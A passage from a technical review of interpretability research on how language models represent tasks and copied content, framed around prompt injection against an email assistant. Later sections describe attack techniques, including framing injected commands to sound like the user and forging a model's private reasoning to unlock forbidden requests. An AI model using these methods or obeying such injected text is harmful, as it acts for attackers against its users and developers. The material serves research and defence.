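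In the best models, these vectors raised accuracy on bare questions from below 20% to above 50%. Written instructions can raise it much further (Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct averaged 85% with its five best instructions), but the gain shows that a few heads carry much of the information about an instructed task.

The heads that carry an instructed task were mostly different from those that carry a demonstrated one. The two top-20 lists shared seven heads in Llama-3.2-3B and four in Llama-3.1-8B, in both the base and tuned versions. Two random lists of 20 from the 8B model's 1,024 heads would share fewer than one on average, so the overlap is small but probably not due to chance. The effect of instructions was also spread more widely across heads. The top ten heads had on average 2.7 times as much effect with examples as with instructions in the tuned 8B model, and 6.5 times as much in the base model.

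Davidson and colleagues then took the heads they had found with one prompt format, instructions or examples, and built vectors from those heads' outputs on the other. Accuracy fell in every case, but usually less when they applied instruction heads to examples than when they applied example heads to instructions. They conclude that models follow instructions using heads that play a minor role in learning from examples, and that the main example heads are less useful for instructions.

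The indirect effects only partly support this asymmetry, so the case for it rests mainly on the accuracy results. In the tuned 8B model, instruction heads had an average effect of 0.0037 on prompts with examples, and example heads had an average effect of 0.0019 on prompts with instructions. But effects were larger on prompts with examples even for each format's own heads, which averaged 0.0147 for examples and 0.0067 for instructions. On the other format's prompts, each set therefore had about a quarter of the effect of that format's own heads. In the other three models with published figures, this fraction was larger for the example heads.

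Adding both vectors at once usually worked better than adding either alone, possibly because they contain complementary information. In some models, though, adding the same vector twice worked about as well, so part of the gain came from the stronger intervention.

Luo, Darrell and Bar (2024) conclude in *Vision-Language Models Create Cross-Modal Task Representations* that, in models that accept both images and text, examples, instructions and images lead to a shared representation of the task. They took a task vector from text examples such as "Greece: Athens" and inserted it while the model processed an image. Idefics2 then answered 51% of questions correctly, compared with 18% when it had the same text examples in its prompt. Vectors from written instructions also worked on images.

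These results can both be true because different heads can write similar vectors into the residual stream, and a vector can trigger a task in a new format without matching the vector that format would normally produce. *Causality ≠ Invariance* (Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson, 2026) compared open-ended questions with multiple-choice ones in Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 models of up to 72 billion parameters. Even though every prompt contained worked examples, function vectors for the same relation, such as "antonym", were nearly orthogonal between the two formats.

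In one test on Llama 3.1 70B, vectors for the antonym task contained the format of the prompts they came from as well as the task. The test prompt had three antonym pairs, then two translations into French, then the word "salty". The model gave the start of a French translation a higher probability than "sweet", which got only 2%. Adding an antonym vector from open-ended English prompts raised the probability of "sweet" by 56 percentage points. A vector from French prompts instead made pieces of French words more likely, and one from multiple-choice prompts raised the probability of the opening bracket of an answer option by 53 percentage points.

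Opiełka and colleagues also searched for heads whose outputs were similar whenever the relation was the same, whatever the format. They added up these heads' outputs to get a "concept vector," which raised "sweet" by 35 to 54 points whichever format it came from. At most four of the top 20 of these heads were also among the top 20 function-vector heads. Concept vectors could strengthen one of two competing tasks, but they had little effect on a prompt that didn't already contain the task. So the heads that represent "antonym" most generally are mostly not the ones that make the model produce antonyms, and someone who looked for the task by its meaning alone might pick the wrong components.

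### When the task representation forms

In *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models*, Li, Campbell and colleagues (2025) tested which tokens carry a transferable representation of the task. Their prompts consisted of lines beginning "Q:" and "A:". They repeated the overwriting experiment at each formatting token, searching for the best layer each time. In base versions of Gemma 3, only vectors from the colon just before the answer reliably transferred the task. For most tasks, vectors from the other formatting tokens restored almost no performance.

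By contrast, a linear probe classified which of 14 tasks the prompt demonstrated almost perfectly from any of the formatting tokens. Differences in vocabulary, such as countries in one task and verbs in another, might explain some of that accuracy, but it stayed high on nine list-processing tasks that shared their vocabulary. So the model carries information about the task through most of the prompt, but it doesn't form a representation that can trigger the task until it is about to answer.

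The transferable version often covers only the next step. In one mixed task, the input "Gambia, heavy, Game & Watch" requires a capital, an antonym and a manufacturer, so the correct output is "Banjul, light, Nintendo". A vector from the colon typically restored only the first answer. Li and colleagues then inserted vectors at the commas between the answers. Vectors from the colon produced the next answer less than 1% of the time, while vectors from the matching commas in the example prompts produced it 20% to 46% of the time, depending on the model. Even the comma vectors had almost no effect on later answers. The model appears to build each subtask's representation shortly before using it.

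This was not true of every task. When the task was to reverse a list, for example, one vector could support the whole answer. Two counting tasks hardly transferred, although the models learned them well from examples. These tasks may require the model to track intermediate results across several tokens or layers, which a single vector at one layer cannot supply. The main findings also held in Qwen3 models, with some differences in which tokens could help restore a task.

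### Instruction-tuned models

Instruction tuning seems to make instructed tasks easier to extract. Davidson and colleagues studied OLMo-2, which has public checkpoints from each stage of training. Their instruction vectors became more effective after supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates good responses, and again after preference training, in which it learns to favour the better of two responses. A final stage of reinforcement learning made little difference. Vectors from tuned models also worked nearly as well in three of the corresponding base models, but in the Llama 3.2 models they had little effect or slightly hurt performance. A base model can therefore often execute an instructed task that it represents poorly on its own.

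*Steerable but Not Decodable* (Nadaf, 2026) compared base and tuned versions of three models on 12 tasks. Tuning raised average steering accuracy by 21 percentage points in Llama-3.1-8B, 9 in Gemma-2-9B and 7 in Mistral-7B. The steering vectors came from the difference between average activations with and without examples, not from selected attention heads. The test prompts already named the task, as in "The opposite of X is". Steering also worked best on tasks the model could do without it, so the gain may partly reflect that the tuned models were better at the tasks.

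The same study gives another reason to distinguish what researchers can read from what the model can use. In 10 of 72 combinations of task and model, steering worked even though researchers could not read the correct answer from any intermediate layer with the model's own output matrix. A small trained network recovered the answer in five of those ten.

*Patches of Nonlinearity* (Bigoulaeva, Rohweder et al., 2026) is the most detailed study of how tuned models represent written instructions. It used base, fine-tuned and preference-trained versions of OLMo-2. Each prompt gave an instruction ("Given an adjective, state its antonym.") followed by a query. The researchers saved the residual stream at the instruction's final punctuation mark, before the model had processed the query. They then ran the query with a meaningless filler token in place of the instruction, and replaced the filler's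 vector with the saved one. The model ranked the correct answer higher as a result, which shows that it had already condensed the instruction into a usable form by that punctuation mark.

Restoring two layers together helped more than the sum of their separate effects, which were small. On a task about whether an animal can fly, layers 3 and 7 were one of the best pairs. Methods that test one component at a time, including the ranking of attention heads used to build function vectors, could therefore miss components that matter only in combination.

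A linear probe could identify the task from these vectors with over 98% accuracy in both base and tuned models, so tuning does not create the distinction between tasks. To see how the model uses the vectors, Bigoulaeva and colleagues traced the paths information took from the end of the instruction to the answer. The active heads were similar across instructions in the early layers but differed in the later layers. They conclude that the vector selects which circuit will process the query, and that this depends on instruction tuning. They traced only models with 1 billion parameters, which is limited evidence for a claim about tuned models in general.

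Two differences between the experiments could explain why this representation forms early while the one in Li and colleagues' experiments forms just in time. First, a written instruction is complete at its full stop, whereas a model working from examples can keep refining its guess about the task. Second, Li and colleagues replaced one layer at a time, which would have missed a representation that works only across several layers. Nobody has yet run both procedures on the same prompts in a large instruction-tuned model.

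On either account, researchers are unlikely to find one lasting place where the model stores the task. Which attention heads are involved depends on whether the prompt gives instructions or examples, the vector depends on the format, and the usable representation can be limited to a few tokens and a single subtask. In the email assistant, researchers who read the activations at the start of the reply might find only "summarise", because the model might not represent "forward the inbox" until after the summary, just before the function call.

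The experiments also leave out the situation that matters most for prompt injection, in which an instruction appears inside the content. Bigoulaeva and colleagues deliberately kept the instruction and the query apart, and note that real prompts often mix them. When their instruction about flying animals had two sentences, the strongest paths to the answer began at the first full stop, where the first sentence already formed a complete instruction. The attacker's line is also a complete instruction ending in a full stop, in the middle of the text that the model should summarise. If the model condenses instructions wherever they end, it may condense the attacker's too.

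## Whether the parts that copy content are distinct from the parts that carry the task

Function vectors show that a few attention heads can carry a task from one prompt to another. Separation by function also requires different components to carry the content. Researchers had already discovered heads that copy text, and for a while it seemed that those heads might also carry the task.

### Induction heads and retrieval heads

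An induction head continues a sequence that has already appeared in the prompt. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) gives the example "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", which these heads continue with "sat on the mat". Two heads in different layers produce this effect. The earlier head adds information about the previous token to each token's vector, so the vector for "sat" records that "cat" came just before. In a later layer, the induction head at the second "cat" attends to "sat" because the vector there records a preceding "cat". The head then makes "sat" more likely as the next token.

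Olsson and colleagues define induction heads by their behaviour on repeated sequences of random tokens. When a token recurs, an induction head attends to the token that followed it the first time and raises that token's probability. This rule works for any pair of tokens, so induction heads can help a model reproduce an email address from its prompt that it never saw in training.

Olsson and colleagues suggested that induction heads, including fuzzier versions that match similar tokens, might account for most in-context learning in models of every size. Their evidence was causal for small models but mostly correlational for large ones. If they were right, models would learn tasks from examples largely by copying, and the parts that copy content would be mostly the same as the parts that carry the task.

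Retrieval heads copy relevant words from the prompt into the answer. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, found them by hiding one sentence, the "needle", in a long unrelated text and asking a question that only the needle answers. One needle recommended eating a sandwich in Dolores Park as the best thing to do in San Francisco. At each step of the answer, a head counts as copying if the token that gets most of its attention lies in the needle and is also the token that the model generates. If $k$ is the set of tokens in the needle and $g_h$ is the set that head $h$ copies, the head's retrieval score is

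$$\text{score}_h = \frac{|g_h \cap k|}{|k|}.$$

Wu and colleagues hid a short passage, the "needle", in a long text and scored each attention head by the fraction of the needle's tokens it copied, so a head that copied nine of ten tokens scored 0.9. They averaged the scores over about 600 tests per model and counted every head above 0.1 as a retrieval head. Only about 3% to 6% of heads qualified. Disabling the top 50 brought every model's score on the needle test below 50%, while disabling random heads did much less damage. Without its retrieval heads, one model still wrote fluently but recommended going to the beach instead of giving the answer in the needle.

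Disabling retrieval heads also hurt step-by-step reasoning and question answering on news articles, but hardly affected answers the model gave directly from memory. Chat models had largely the same retrieval heads as their base models, with correlations above 0.8 between the heads' scores in the two models.

### Copying words and copying meaning

A good summary rarely repeats an email word for word, so copying single tokens is not enough. Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025), in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, found that models also have heads that copy whole words by meaning. To find these "concept" heads, they used words that the model splits into several tokens, such as "waxwing", which becomes "w", "ax" and "wing". Each prompt contained random tokens, then such a word, then the same random tokens again. They took each head's output at the last token before the word was due to reappear,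 and patched it into a prompt with a different first half. If the patch made "ax" more likely after "w", the head had probably carried the whole word. To find heads that copy one token at a time, they replaced the word with random tokens and measured the probability of the next token.

The two rankings had few top heads in common. Token heads attended to the next token to copy, while concept heads attended mostly to the end of the next word. In Llama-2-7B, disabling token heads stopped the model from copying nonsense but left translation intact. Disabling concept heads reduced accuracy on translations, synonyms and antonyms but did not affect verbatim copying. The model could still copy ordinary English words after either intervention, because either set of heads was enough. The results for Pythia-6.9B were less clear.

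Llama-2-7B paraphrased sentences that it would otherwise have copied exactly when its top 32 token heads were disabled. It changed "my comments to his lines" to "my comments on his lines" and dropped the phrase "not without pleasure". Llama-3-8B, also with token heads disabled, was asked to copy a Python loop and wrote a one-line version. Feucht and colleagues compare this paraphrasing to deep dyslexia, a reading disorder in which one patient read "canary" as "parrot".

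Content can therefore pass through the network in at least two ways. If a defence blocked verbatim copying from the email, the meaning of the attacker's line could still reach the reply through the concept heads.

### Disabling one kind of head at a time

Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, tested directly whether copying heads also carry the task. They scored every head in 12 base models (70 million to 7 billion parameters) in two ways. The induction score measures how much of a head's attention follows the repeat pattern on random tokens. The function-vector score is the indirect effect that Todd and colleagues used to select heads. In seven models, no head was in the top 2% on both scores. In the other five, the two top groups overlapped by 5% to 15%.

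The two scores were still correlated. In most models, the top heads on one score ranked at around the 90th to 95th percentile on the other, so disabling the best induction heads also removes some capacity to carry tasks. To control for this, Yin and Steinhardt ran a second set of ablations in which they left the top 2% of heads on the other score untouched. They disabled each head by replacing its output with its average output, then measured accuracy on 19 tasks that they had not used to select the heads, with ten worked examples per prompt.

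With this control, disabling induction heads in models above a billion parameters did about as little harm as disabling random heads. Disabling function-vector heads reduced accuracy substantially, and the gap between the two effects widened with model size. The damage attributed to induction heads in earlier ablation studies probably came from heads that were both induction and function-vector heads.

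The two groups also measured different things. Olsson and colleagues defined in-context learning as the improvement in a model's predictions between the 50th and the 500th token of a text. Yin and Steinhardt found that, by that measure, induction heads mattered more than function-vector heads in models with more than 345 million parameters, although the difference shrank in larger models. Copying helps a model predict running text, which often repeats itself, but contributes much less to working out a task from examples.

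Induction heads, which copy content, and function-vector heads, which carry the task, seem to have a common origin. In seven Pythia models, induction heads appeared after about 1,000 of 143,000 training steps and function-vector heads after about 16,000. Many function-vector heads started with high induction scores, which fell as their function-vector scores rose. No head developed in the opposite direction. Yin and Steinhardt suggest that some heads begin with simple copying and then switch to a more effective method. They think it less likely that these heads do several things at once, because disabling function-vector heads with low induction scores still considerably hurt performance. Neither explanation fully accounts for the heads that carry tasks but were never strong copiers.

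Yang, Cho and Inoue (2025), in *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning*, reached a different conclusion about induction heads. They studied classification, for example labelling film reviews as positive or negative, and split the problem in two. "Task recognition" means knowing which labels are allowed, and "task learning" means knowing which label fits the current text. For a head with output $a$ at the last token, the scores are

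$$\text{TR} = \lVert \Pi a \rVert, \qquad \text{TL} = \frac{\operatorname{mean}_{y' \neq y^*}\; a \cdot (u_{y^*} - u_{y'})}{\lVert \Pi a \rVert}.$$

Here $u_y$ is the vector the model uses to calculate the score for label $y$, $y^*$ is the correct label, and $\Pi a$ is the part of the head's output that lies in the space spanned by the label vectors. A head that promotes both "positive" and "negative" has a high recognition score. A head has a high learning score if its effect on the labels is mainly to raise the correct one above the other.

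In Llama-3-8B, disabling the top 3% of recognition heads cut the share of answers that were valid labels from nearly 100% to about 20%. Disabling the top 3% of learning heads lowered accuracy by about 30% but the share of valid labels by only about 10%. Scrambling the letters of the example texts left nothing to learn about how texts match labels. The learning heads then had almost no effect, while the recognition heads still mattered.

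Induction heads overlapped more with recognition heads than with learning heads. The top 10% of induction heads ranked on average around the top 20% for recognition but only around the top 50% for learning, and disabling them did the same kind of damage as disabling recognition heads. So in this experiment, heads that copy also carried part of the task. This is probably partly because the correct label in a classification prompt usually appears among the examples, so copying labels narrows down the answer. In contrast, a prompt that gives the capitals of Greece and Peru and then asks for Kenya's does not contain "Nairobi". Yang, Cho and Inoue also disabled heads that had both properties, which Yin and Steinhardt had left intact in their second experiment.

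### Task heads and retrieval heads in tuned models

Those comparisons used worked examples. In *The Atlas of In-Context Learning*, Kahardipraja, Achtibat and colleagues (2025) studied how three instruction-tuned models answer written questions about a document, which is closer to the email assistant's situation. They traced the score of the model's answer backwards through the network and credited each attention head for the tokens it drew on. They called the heads that drew most on the question "task heads" and those that drew most on the answer's position in the document "retrieval heads". Credit for the question peaked in the middle layers, and credit for the answer peaked in later ones. The method allows the same head to appear on both lists.

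The researchers then tested each kind of head using short biographies. For task heads, they asked a question about one biography, such as where the person had studied, and saved the heads' outputs. They amplified these outputs two- or threefold and inserted them after another biography that had no question. After a biography of Tim Berners-Lee, for example, the models answered "The Queen's College". For retrieval heads, they hid the title of a poem in a biography and forced the heads to attend to it. The table shows how much of the expected answer the models produced with these interventions and with the same interventions on random heads.

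| Model | Task heads | Random heads | Retrieval heads | Random heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 94.8% | 18.0% | 93.5% | 15.9% |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 88.5% | 9.5% | 97.0% | 8.6% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 88.0% | 7.5% | 87.4% | 3.9% |

The task heads could supply a question without its answer, which came from the new biography. This is good evidence that tuned models separate carrying the task from copying content. The retrieval test is weaker evidence, because the intervention enormously increased the attention to the title. It shows that the heads it tested copy whatever they attend to, even a poem title that makes no sense in context, but it doesn't show how the model normally directs their attention.

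The task heads were also specific to the kind of task. The heads found for question answering did not work for translation, so Kahardipraja and colleagues had to find a separate set of 15. Yang, Cho and Inoue saw something similar in classification, where recognition heads were much the same across datasets but learning heads varied widely. A developer who wanted to monitor the task heads of an assistant that summarises, translates and calls functions might need several lists of heads.

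### What a double dissociation requires

In neuropsychology, a double dissociation is a pair of patients, one who has lost ability A but kept B and another who has lost B but kept A. Such a pair suggests that the two abilities depend on at least partly different brain mechanisms. In *Task Schema and Binding*, Kim (2025) claims an equivalent result for language models. Kim distinguishes a type of task, such as matching people with sports, from a specific pairing, such as Tim with basketball.

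To test the type of task, Kim replaced the output of a late MLP layer at the last token with the output from another prompt. The effect preserved by this patch is

$$\text{preservation} = \frac{P_{\text{patched}} - P_{\text{baseline}}}{P_{\text{examples}} - P_{\text{baseline}}},$$

where the denominator is the gain in probability that the worked examples normally bring. When the other prompt belonged to the same category, the patch preserved 113.8% of the effect on average across eight models, so it worked slightly better than the prompt's own examples. When the other prompt belonged to a different category, it preserved only 0.9%. Patching from a prompt about food into one about sport shifted the output towards food in every trial.

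To test how the 24-layer model OPT-1.3B handles pairings, Kim gave it a prompt that paired Tim with tennis. Near the end of the model, Kim replaced the entire residual stream at the last token with the one from a prompt that paired Tim with basketball. The model then answered "basketball" in 62% of cases. Kim concludes that the type of task and the pairing depend on separable mechanisms.

The experiments do not support that conclusion. The residual stream contains the output of every earlier MLP layer, so replacing the stream also replaces whatever those layers have added about the type of task. The pairing test could not reveal whether the type of task moved along with the pairing, because both prompts were about sports. Showing independence would require one patch that changes the type of task without changing the pairing, and another that does the reverse. The success rates of the patches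 tested, 100% for one and 62% for the other, do not demonstrate either effect.

The two percentages also measure different kinds of success. The food patch only had to raise the combined probability of 50 food words, whereas the basketball patch had to make one exact word the model's first choice. An MLP layer that only raised the probability of "pizza" would pass the food test without representing a type of task. This is a real possibility so late in the network, where Todd and colleagues found that function vectors lose most of their effect. In one passage, Kim reports 83.3% success for pairings that the model already favoured and 41.7% for unfamiliar ones, but another passage reverses the two figures. The safest reading is that late MLP outputs differ between categories of task and influence the category of the answer.

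Feucht and colleagues came closer to a double dissociation by applying the same intervention to two sets of heads. They patched concept heads from a prompt translating the Spanish word for "child" into Italian, into a prompt translating a different word from Japanese to Chinese. Llama-2-7B then wrote the Chinese word for "child", so the patch had changed the content but not the output language. When they instead patched function-vector heads from a French–English prompt into a German–Russian one, the model tended to translate the original German word into English, keeping the content but changing the output language. However, in each of the two Llama models, a single head ranked first among both the concept heads and the function-vector heads, by a large margin among the latter, which weakens the evidence that the two sets are distinct.

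Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025) built the contrast into the prompts in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*. Llama-3-70B had to complete three-word sequences in which the last word repeated either the first or the second. The table illustrates the two tests with invented words and shows one worked example, while the real prompts had two.

| What differs | Original prompt | Prompt supplying the patch | Result if a head carries the rule | Result if a head carries the word |
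|---|---|---|---|---|
| The rule | cup dog cup; sun tea (answer: sun) | dog cup cup; tea sun (answer: sun) | tea | sun |
| The word | cup dog cup; sun tea (answer: sun) | cup dog cup; tea sun (answer: tea) | sun | tea |

In the first row, both prompts have the answer "sun", but for different reasons. Patching in a head that carries the rule "repeat the second word" changes the answer to "tea", while patching in one that carries only the word "sun" has no effect. In the second row, only the head that carries the word changes the answer. At the last token, heads in the middle layers behaved as if they carried the rule, and heads in later layers as if they carried the word. The scores for the two kinds were largely unrelated, and disabling either kind quickly reduced the probability of the correct answer to zero.

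The rule heads were nearly the same as the function-vector heads (their scores correlated at 0.82) and overlapped little with ordinary induction heads (0.13). This is the clearest evidence that one set of heads represents the task and another copies the word. But it comes from one model and one artificial task, and even there the rule heads' outputs kept some information about the particular words.

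### Roles that move between heads

Retrieval scores are averages, so they can make a changing group of heads look fixed. Lin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic*, therefore checked at every generated token which heads were copying from the needle. In Llama 3.1 8B, about 13 heads copied at a typical step, but 238 of the model's 1,024 heads copied at least once. On a scale from 0 (no heads in common) to 1 (identical), the groups at consecutive steps had a similarity of only 0.28, and their similarity to the fixed list of the top 20 heads was 0.35.

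Disabling whichever heads were copying at each step almost eliminated retrieval, while disabling the same number of heads from the fixed list did much less harm. This comparison favours the changing group, because Lin and colleagues selected those heads after seeing which had attended to the right token. But it shows that a fixed list misses much of the copying. The changes were also not random, since a small trained network could identify the active heads fairly accurately from the model's final activations at the same step.

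Other heads can partly take over when researchers disable the active ones. In Lin and colleagues' tests, the replacements often included five or more of the top 20 heads from the fixed list, but accuracy still fell from 100% to zero by the time the researchers disabled 20 active heads at each step. Wu and colleagues also saw partial recovery. With some retrieval heads disabled, a model might recall only part of the information, such as the sandwich but not Dolores Park. For tasks learned from examples, Kim found that disabling any single head in OPT-1.3B lowered accuracy by at most 4.17%.

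These backup heads make the ablation results above harder to interpret, especially where disabling a group of heads did not impair the task. "Task head" and "retrieval head" are best understood as roles that heads perform in particular prompts, sometimes for only a few tokens. The two roles seem more distinct than the sets of heads that perform them.

### From function to source

Suppose that these roles are distinct enough to count as separation by function. The email assistant could still forward the inbox, for the following reasons:

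1. Some components build a representation of the task from text in the prompt.
2. They do so for any text that reads as a task, whichever channel it came through.
3. Later components carry out the represented task without checking its source.
4. Copying components supply the content that the task calls for, including content from an attacker.
5. So a model with separate components for task and content can still obey an injected instruction.

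Researchers have tested the first premise many times. Work on function vectors and task vectors establishes it for worked examples, and the experiments with biographies extend it to written questions in tuned models. Most of the tasks tested were simple and had short answers, so the evidence is weaker for an instruction such as "forward the whole inbox", which requires a function call.

The crucial premise is that task components respond to any task-like text, and the experiments described here support it only indirectly. Most of them used base models that had no training with role tags, so the task heads could hardly have depended on them. Kahardipraja and colleagues used tuned models but left out the chat format because it gave worse results in early trials. Their prompts also contained only one question, which always came after the document, so the heads they found might respond to questions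 anywhere or mainly to whatever comes last. These experiments show that task heads can work without information about a text's source, but not that they ignore this information when it is available.

The models' behaviour gives some further support. Models that answer SEP's question about crows must be treating it as a request somewhere in the network. Some methods of detecting prompt injections also rely on attention heads that shift from attending to the developer's instruction to attending to the injected one.

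Patching experiments suggest that later components often don't check a task's source. Models answered questions that appeared nowhere in the prompt, and in experiments by Hendel and colleagues, they usually performed an inserted task instead of the one the examples demonstrated. But every inserted vector came from a prompt in which the task was legitimate. If a tuned model does mark tasks by source, those vectors would have carried the mark of a legitimate task, so later layers could have checked the source and still acted on them. Inserting a vector also bypasses any earlier step that might have suppressed it.

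The claim about copying has the most direct support. Induction heads repeat random tokens, and retrieval heads copied poem titles out of biographies, so such heads should also be able to copy an attacker's address. Kahardipraja and colleagues used the retrieval heads' attention to locate the copied word in the document with 84% to 97% accuracy. A developer could compare that location with the boundaries between messages to find out which channel supplied the address, but this would not show who had asked the model to use it.

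The conclusion in the list is only that such a failure is possible. Whether today's assistants fail this way depends on what their task components do when role tags are present.

An experiment with the email assistant could test that. Researchers would put the request to forward the inbox in the user's message in one run and in the email in another, with the normal role tags, and compare the outputs of the task heads. If the outputs were nearly identical, the heads would not be distinguishing between the two sources. The researchers could then insert the heads' output from the email run into a run with a harmless email and see whether the assistant called the forwarding function. If it did, the later layers would not be distinguishing between the sources either. But if the task heads responded only to the request in the user's message, the model would already be separating requests by source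 where it represents the task.

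## Whether models internally track who wrote each piece of text

To respond only to the user's request, the email assistant's task heads need a signal that the attacker's line came from the email. The role tag could provide that signal if its information reaches the tokens that follow. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye et al., ICML 2026) measured whether it does, and concluded that models mostly infer a text's source from its style and follow the style when it conflicts with the tag.

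### Measuring the tag without the style

A probe trained on ordinary chats, using the tag above each token as the label, would probably score well without measuring the tag's effect. Text under user tags is mostly questions and requests, so the probe could learn to recognise requests instead. If it then labelled the attacker's line "user", nobody could tell whether the model had mistaken the line for the user's words or the probe had only detected a request.

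Role probes avoid this by keeping the text constant. For each model, Ye and colleagues took 250 passages of web text, each 1,024 tokens long, and placed a copy of each under every role tag. An advertisement for a barbecue class, for example, appears once as a user message and once as tool output. Because the words are identical, any difference between the activations at "barbecue" in the two copies must come from the tag. The researchers excluded the tag tokens and added random filler so that a passage's position did not indicate its role.

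They then trained a classifier that turns the vector $h$ at one token into a probability for each role $r$:

$$P(r \mid h) = \frac{e^{\,w_r \cdot h + b_r}}{\sum_{r'} e^{\,w_{r'} \cdot h + b_{r'}}}$$

The weights $w_r$ and $b_r$ are learned separately for each layer. A token's Userness is the probability that the probe assigns to "user". Systemness, Toolness and CoTness (from "chain of thought", the model's private reasoning) are defined the same way. An average Userness of 80% is the probe's output, not the model's confidence. Ye and colleagues used only probes that could identify the tag on new web passages and the roles in real conversations, although the training data contained no conversations.

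The accuracy on new web passages shows that models mark the source of text to some extent. When a passage doesn't sound like any particular role, the tag has a detectable effect on how the model represents the tokens after it.

### Style against tag

The first test used a conversation in which a beginner asks gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI model, how to grow tomatoes. With the correct tags, the model's reasoning averaged 85% CoTness on the probe. The same reasoning still scored 82% after the researchers removed every tag, and 85% when they put the whole conversation under user tags. Removing the tags hardly affected the other roles either. The user's text went from 74% to 75% Userness, and the assistant's replies went from 96% to 92% on the corresponding score for assistant text.

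The second test more closely resembles the attacker's email. Ye and colleagues took 200 real conversations and compared the user's text under user tags with the same text under tool tags, in four open models: gpt-oss-20b, gpt-oss-120b, Nemotron-3 and Qwen3-30B-A3B. Under tool tags, Userness stayed between 76% and 88%, when it should have fallen to nearly zero if the models went by the tags. Toolness never rose above 20%. This error appeared in the early layers and persisted through the late ones.

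The cues can be as small as a missing space. In gpt-oss-20b's format, reasoning starts directly after a marker, so a first word such as "The" has no space before it and becomes a different token from "The" in the middle of a text. The token without the space raises CoTness strongly, while the one with the space does not.

Ye and colleagues describe this as the model having a single feature for "this is my reasoning", which both the tag and the style activate. The experiments support a slightly weaker claim. Suppose that a tag adds a vector $\tau$ to a token's activations and that style adds another vector $\sigma$. For a given role, the probe then calculates

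$$w \cdot h = w \cdot h_0 + w \cdot \tau + w \cdot \sigma,$$

where $h_0$ is everything else. During training, the style was the same under every tag. The probe therefore had to find weights that respond to $\tau$, but had no reason to avoid weights that also respond to $\sigma$. A high Userness under tool tags shows that style outweighs the tag along the direction that the probe reads. Information about the tag could survive in another direction, and a probe trained on deliberately mismatched tags and styles might find it. Whether that would help the model depends on which direction its later layers use.

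### Role scores and successful attacks

If later layers use the direction that the probe reads, injected text with higher Userness should succeed more often. Ye and colleagues tested this by giving gpt-oss-20b a shell, a file of fake credentials and a request to summarise a web page that contained a command to upload the file. They framed the command in 212 ways without changing its wording. Some framings stated in plain words who was speaking, some imitated the message formats of other models, some varied the formatting, and 30 gave no sign of a role. The probe scored only the command's tokens, so any change in Userness came from the surrounding text.

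Framings that attributed the command to the user made up 24% of all framings but all of the top 5% by Userness. Over 1,000 attempts, the attack's success rate rose almost steadily with Userness, from 2% in the lowest group to 70% in the highest.

One explanation could be that claiming to be the user simply makes for a better attack, and that Userness only records the claim. To check, the team fitted a regression that includes the claimed role:

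$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = -2.16 + 6.01\,U + 0.84\,[\text{user}] - 0.64\,[\text{tool}]$$

Here $p$ is the probability of success, $U$ is Userness on a scale from 0 to 1, and each bracket equals 1 if the framing claims that role and 0 otherwise. With the claimed role held constant, raising Userness by 0.1 multiplies the odds of success by about 1.8, which would raise a 20% chance to about 31%. Userness therefore helps predict success even after accounting for the claimed role. But framings can differ in other ways, such as how much the command stands out from the page. Showing that Userness causes the compliance would require changing the activations directly.

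### Forged reasoning

A model has even more reason to trust its own reasoning than its user's messages, since reasoning would be useless if the model had to recheck every conclusion. Ye and colleagues exploited this trust. They had a second model write a passage that imitated the target model's private reasoning and concluded that a forbidden request is allowed, then placed it in a user message or a web page. On a standard set of harmful requests, adding these passages raised the attack success rate against leading models of late 2025 from nearly zero to about 60%.

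Absurd justifications, such as the user wearing a green shirt, worked about as well on average as plausible ones. A model evaluating the passage as a stranger's claim should have rejected the absurd ones.

Style mattered a great deal. When the second model rewrote the passages in ordinary prose with the same argument, success against gpt-oss-20b fell from 61% to 10%. The probe scores changed too. The forged passages had averaged 79% CoTness, more than the model's genuine reasoning (68%), probably because the imitation exaggerated the style. After the rewrite they averaged 29% CoTness and 63% Userness, so the probe now mostly placed them where they belonged. The researchers also changed one aspect of the style at a time:

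| Change to the forged passage | CoTness | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| None | 79% | 61% |
| Pronouns | 75% | 58% |
| One typical two-word phrase | 65% | 42% |
| Five typical phrases | 60% | 42% |
| Sentence structure | 42% | 26% |

Over all 626 attempts, success rose from 9% in the group with the lowest CoTness to 90% in the group with the highest. This is weaker evidence than the experiment with the upload command, where the command stayed the same word for word. Here, half of the passages were originals and half were rewrites, so anything else that the rewriting changed would also produce a correlation between CoTness and success.

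The two kinds of confusion can occur together. In 100 attacks through web pages, the upload request and the forged reasoning beside it were both under a tool tag, but the request averaged 51% Userness and 33% Toolness, and the reasoning averaged 84% CoTness and 11% Toolness.

### Why long system prompts lose their force

Developers rely on the system prompt to outrank everything else, but its instructions tend to lose priority as it gets longer. Moving text from the system message to the user message often doesn't change what a model does. One proposed explanation is that attention weakens over long distances. *The Illusion of Role Separation* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) proposes another, that models treat an early position as a sign of priority.

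The role probes support the explanation based on position, at least in gpt-oss-20b. Ye and colleagues removed the tags from 200 conversations, shuffled the turns, and inserted a correctly tagged system prompt at token 100. Untagged text at the very beginning scored close to 100% on Systemness, and the score fell almost steadily from then on. The real system prompt scored about 5%, although Systemness should have jumped there if the model relied on the tag. Even when the system prompt came first, as it normally does, its Systemness dropped quickly from one token to the next. The probe could not have learned this from its training data, in which position carried no information about the role. In the model itself, early position and system tags seem to have overlapping effects, and position has the larger one.

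So if the email program's developer ends a long system prompt with a rule against obeying emails, the model may represent that rule as hardly more authoritative than the text after it. Attackers can exploit position less easily than style, because they can choose how an email is written but can rarely get it placed at the start of the prompt. The position effect therefore weakens the developer's authority without giving it to the attacker.

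Ye and colleagues also tested the scores on 160 prompts in which the system prompt and user message conflict. The ratio of Systemness to Userness predicted which instruction the model would follow with an AUROC of 0.74, compared with 0.59 for prompt length. AUROC is the chance that a random case of one kind scores higher than a random case of the other, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The result may not carry over to other models, because companies train models on system prompts in very different ways.

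### Failing to perceive a role, or perceiving it and disregarding it

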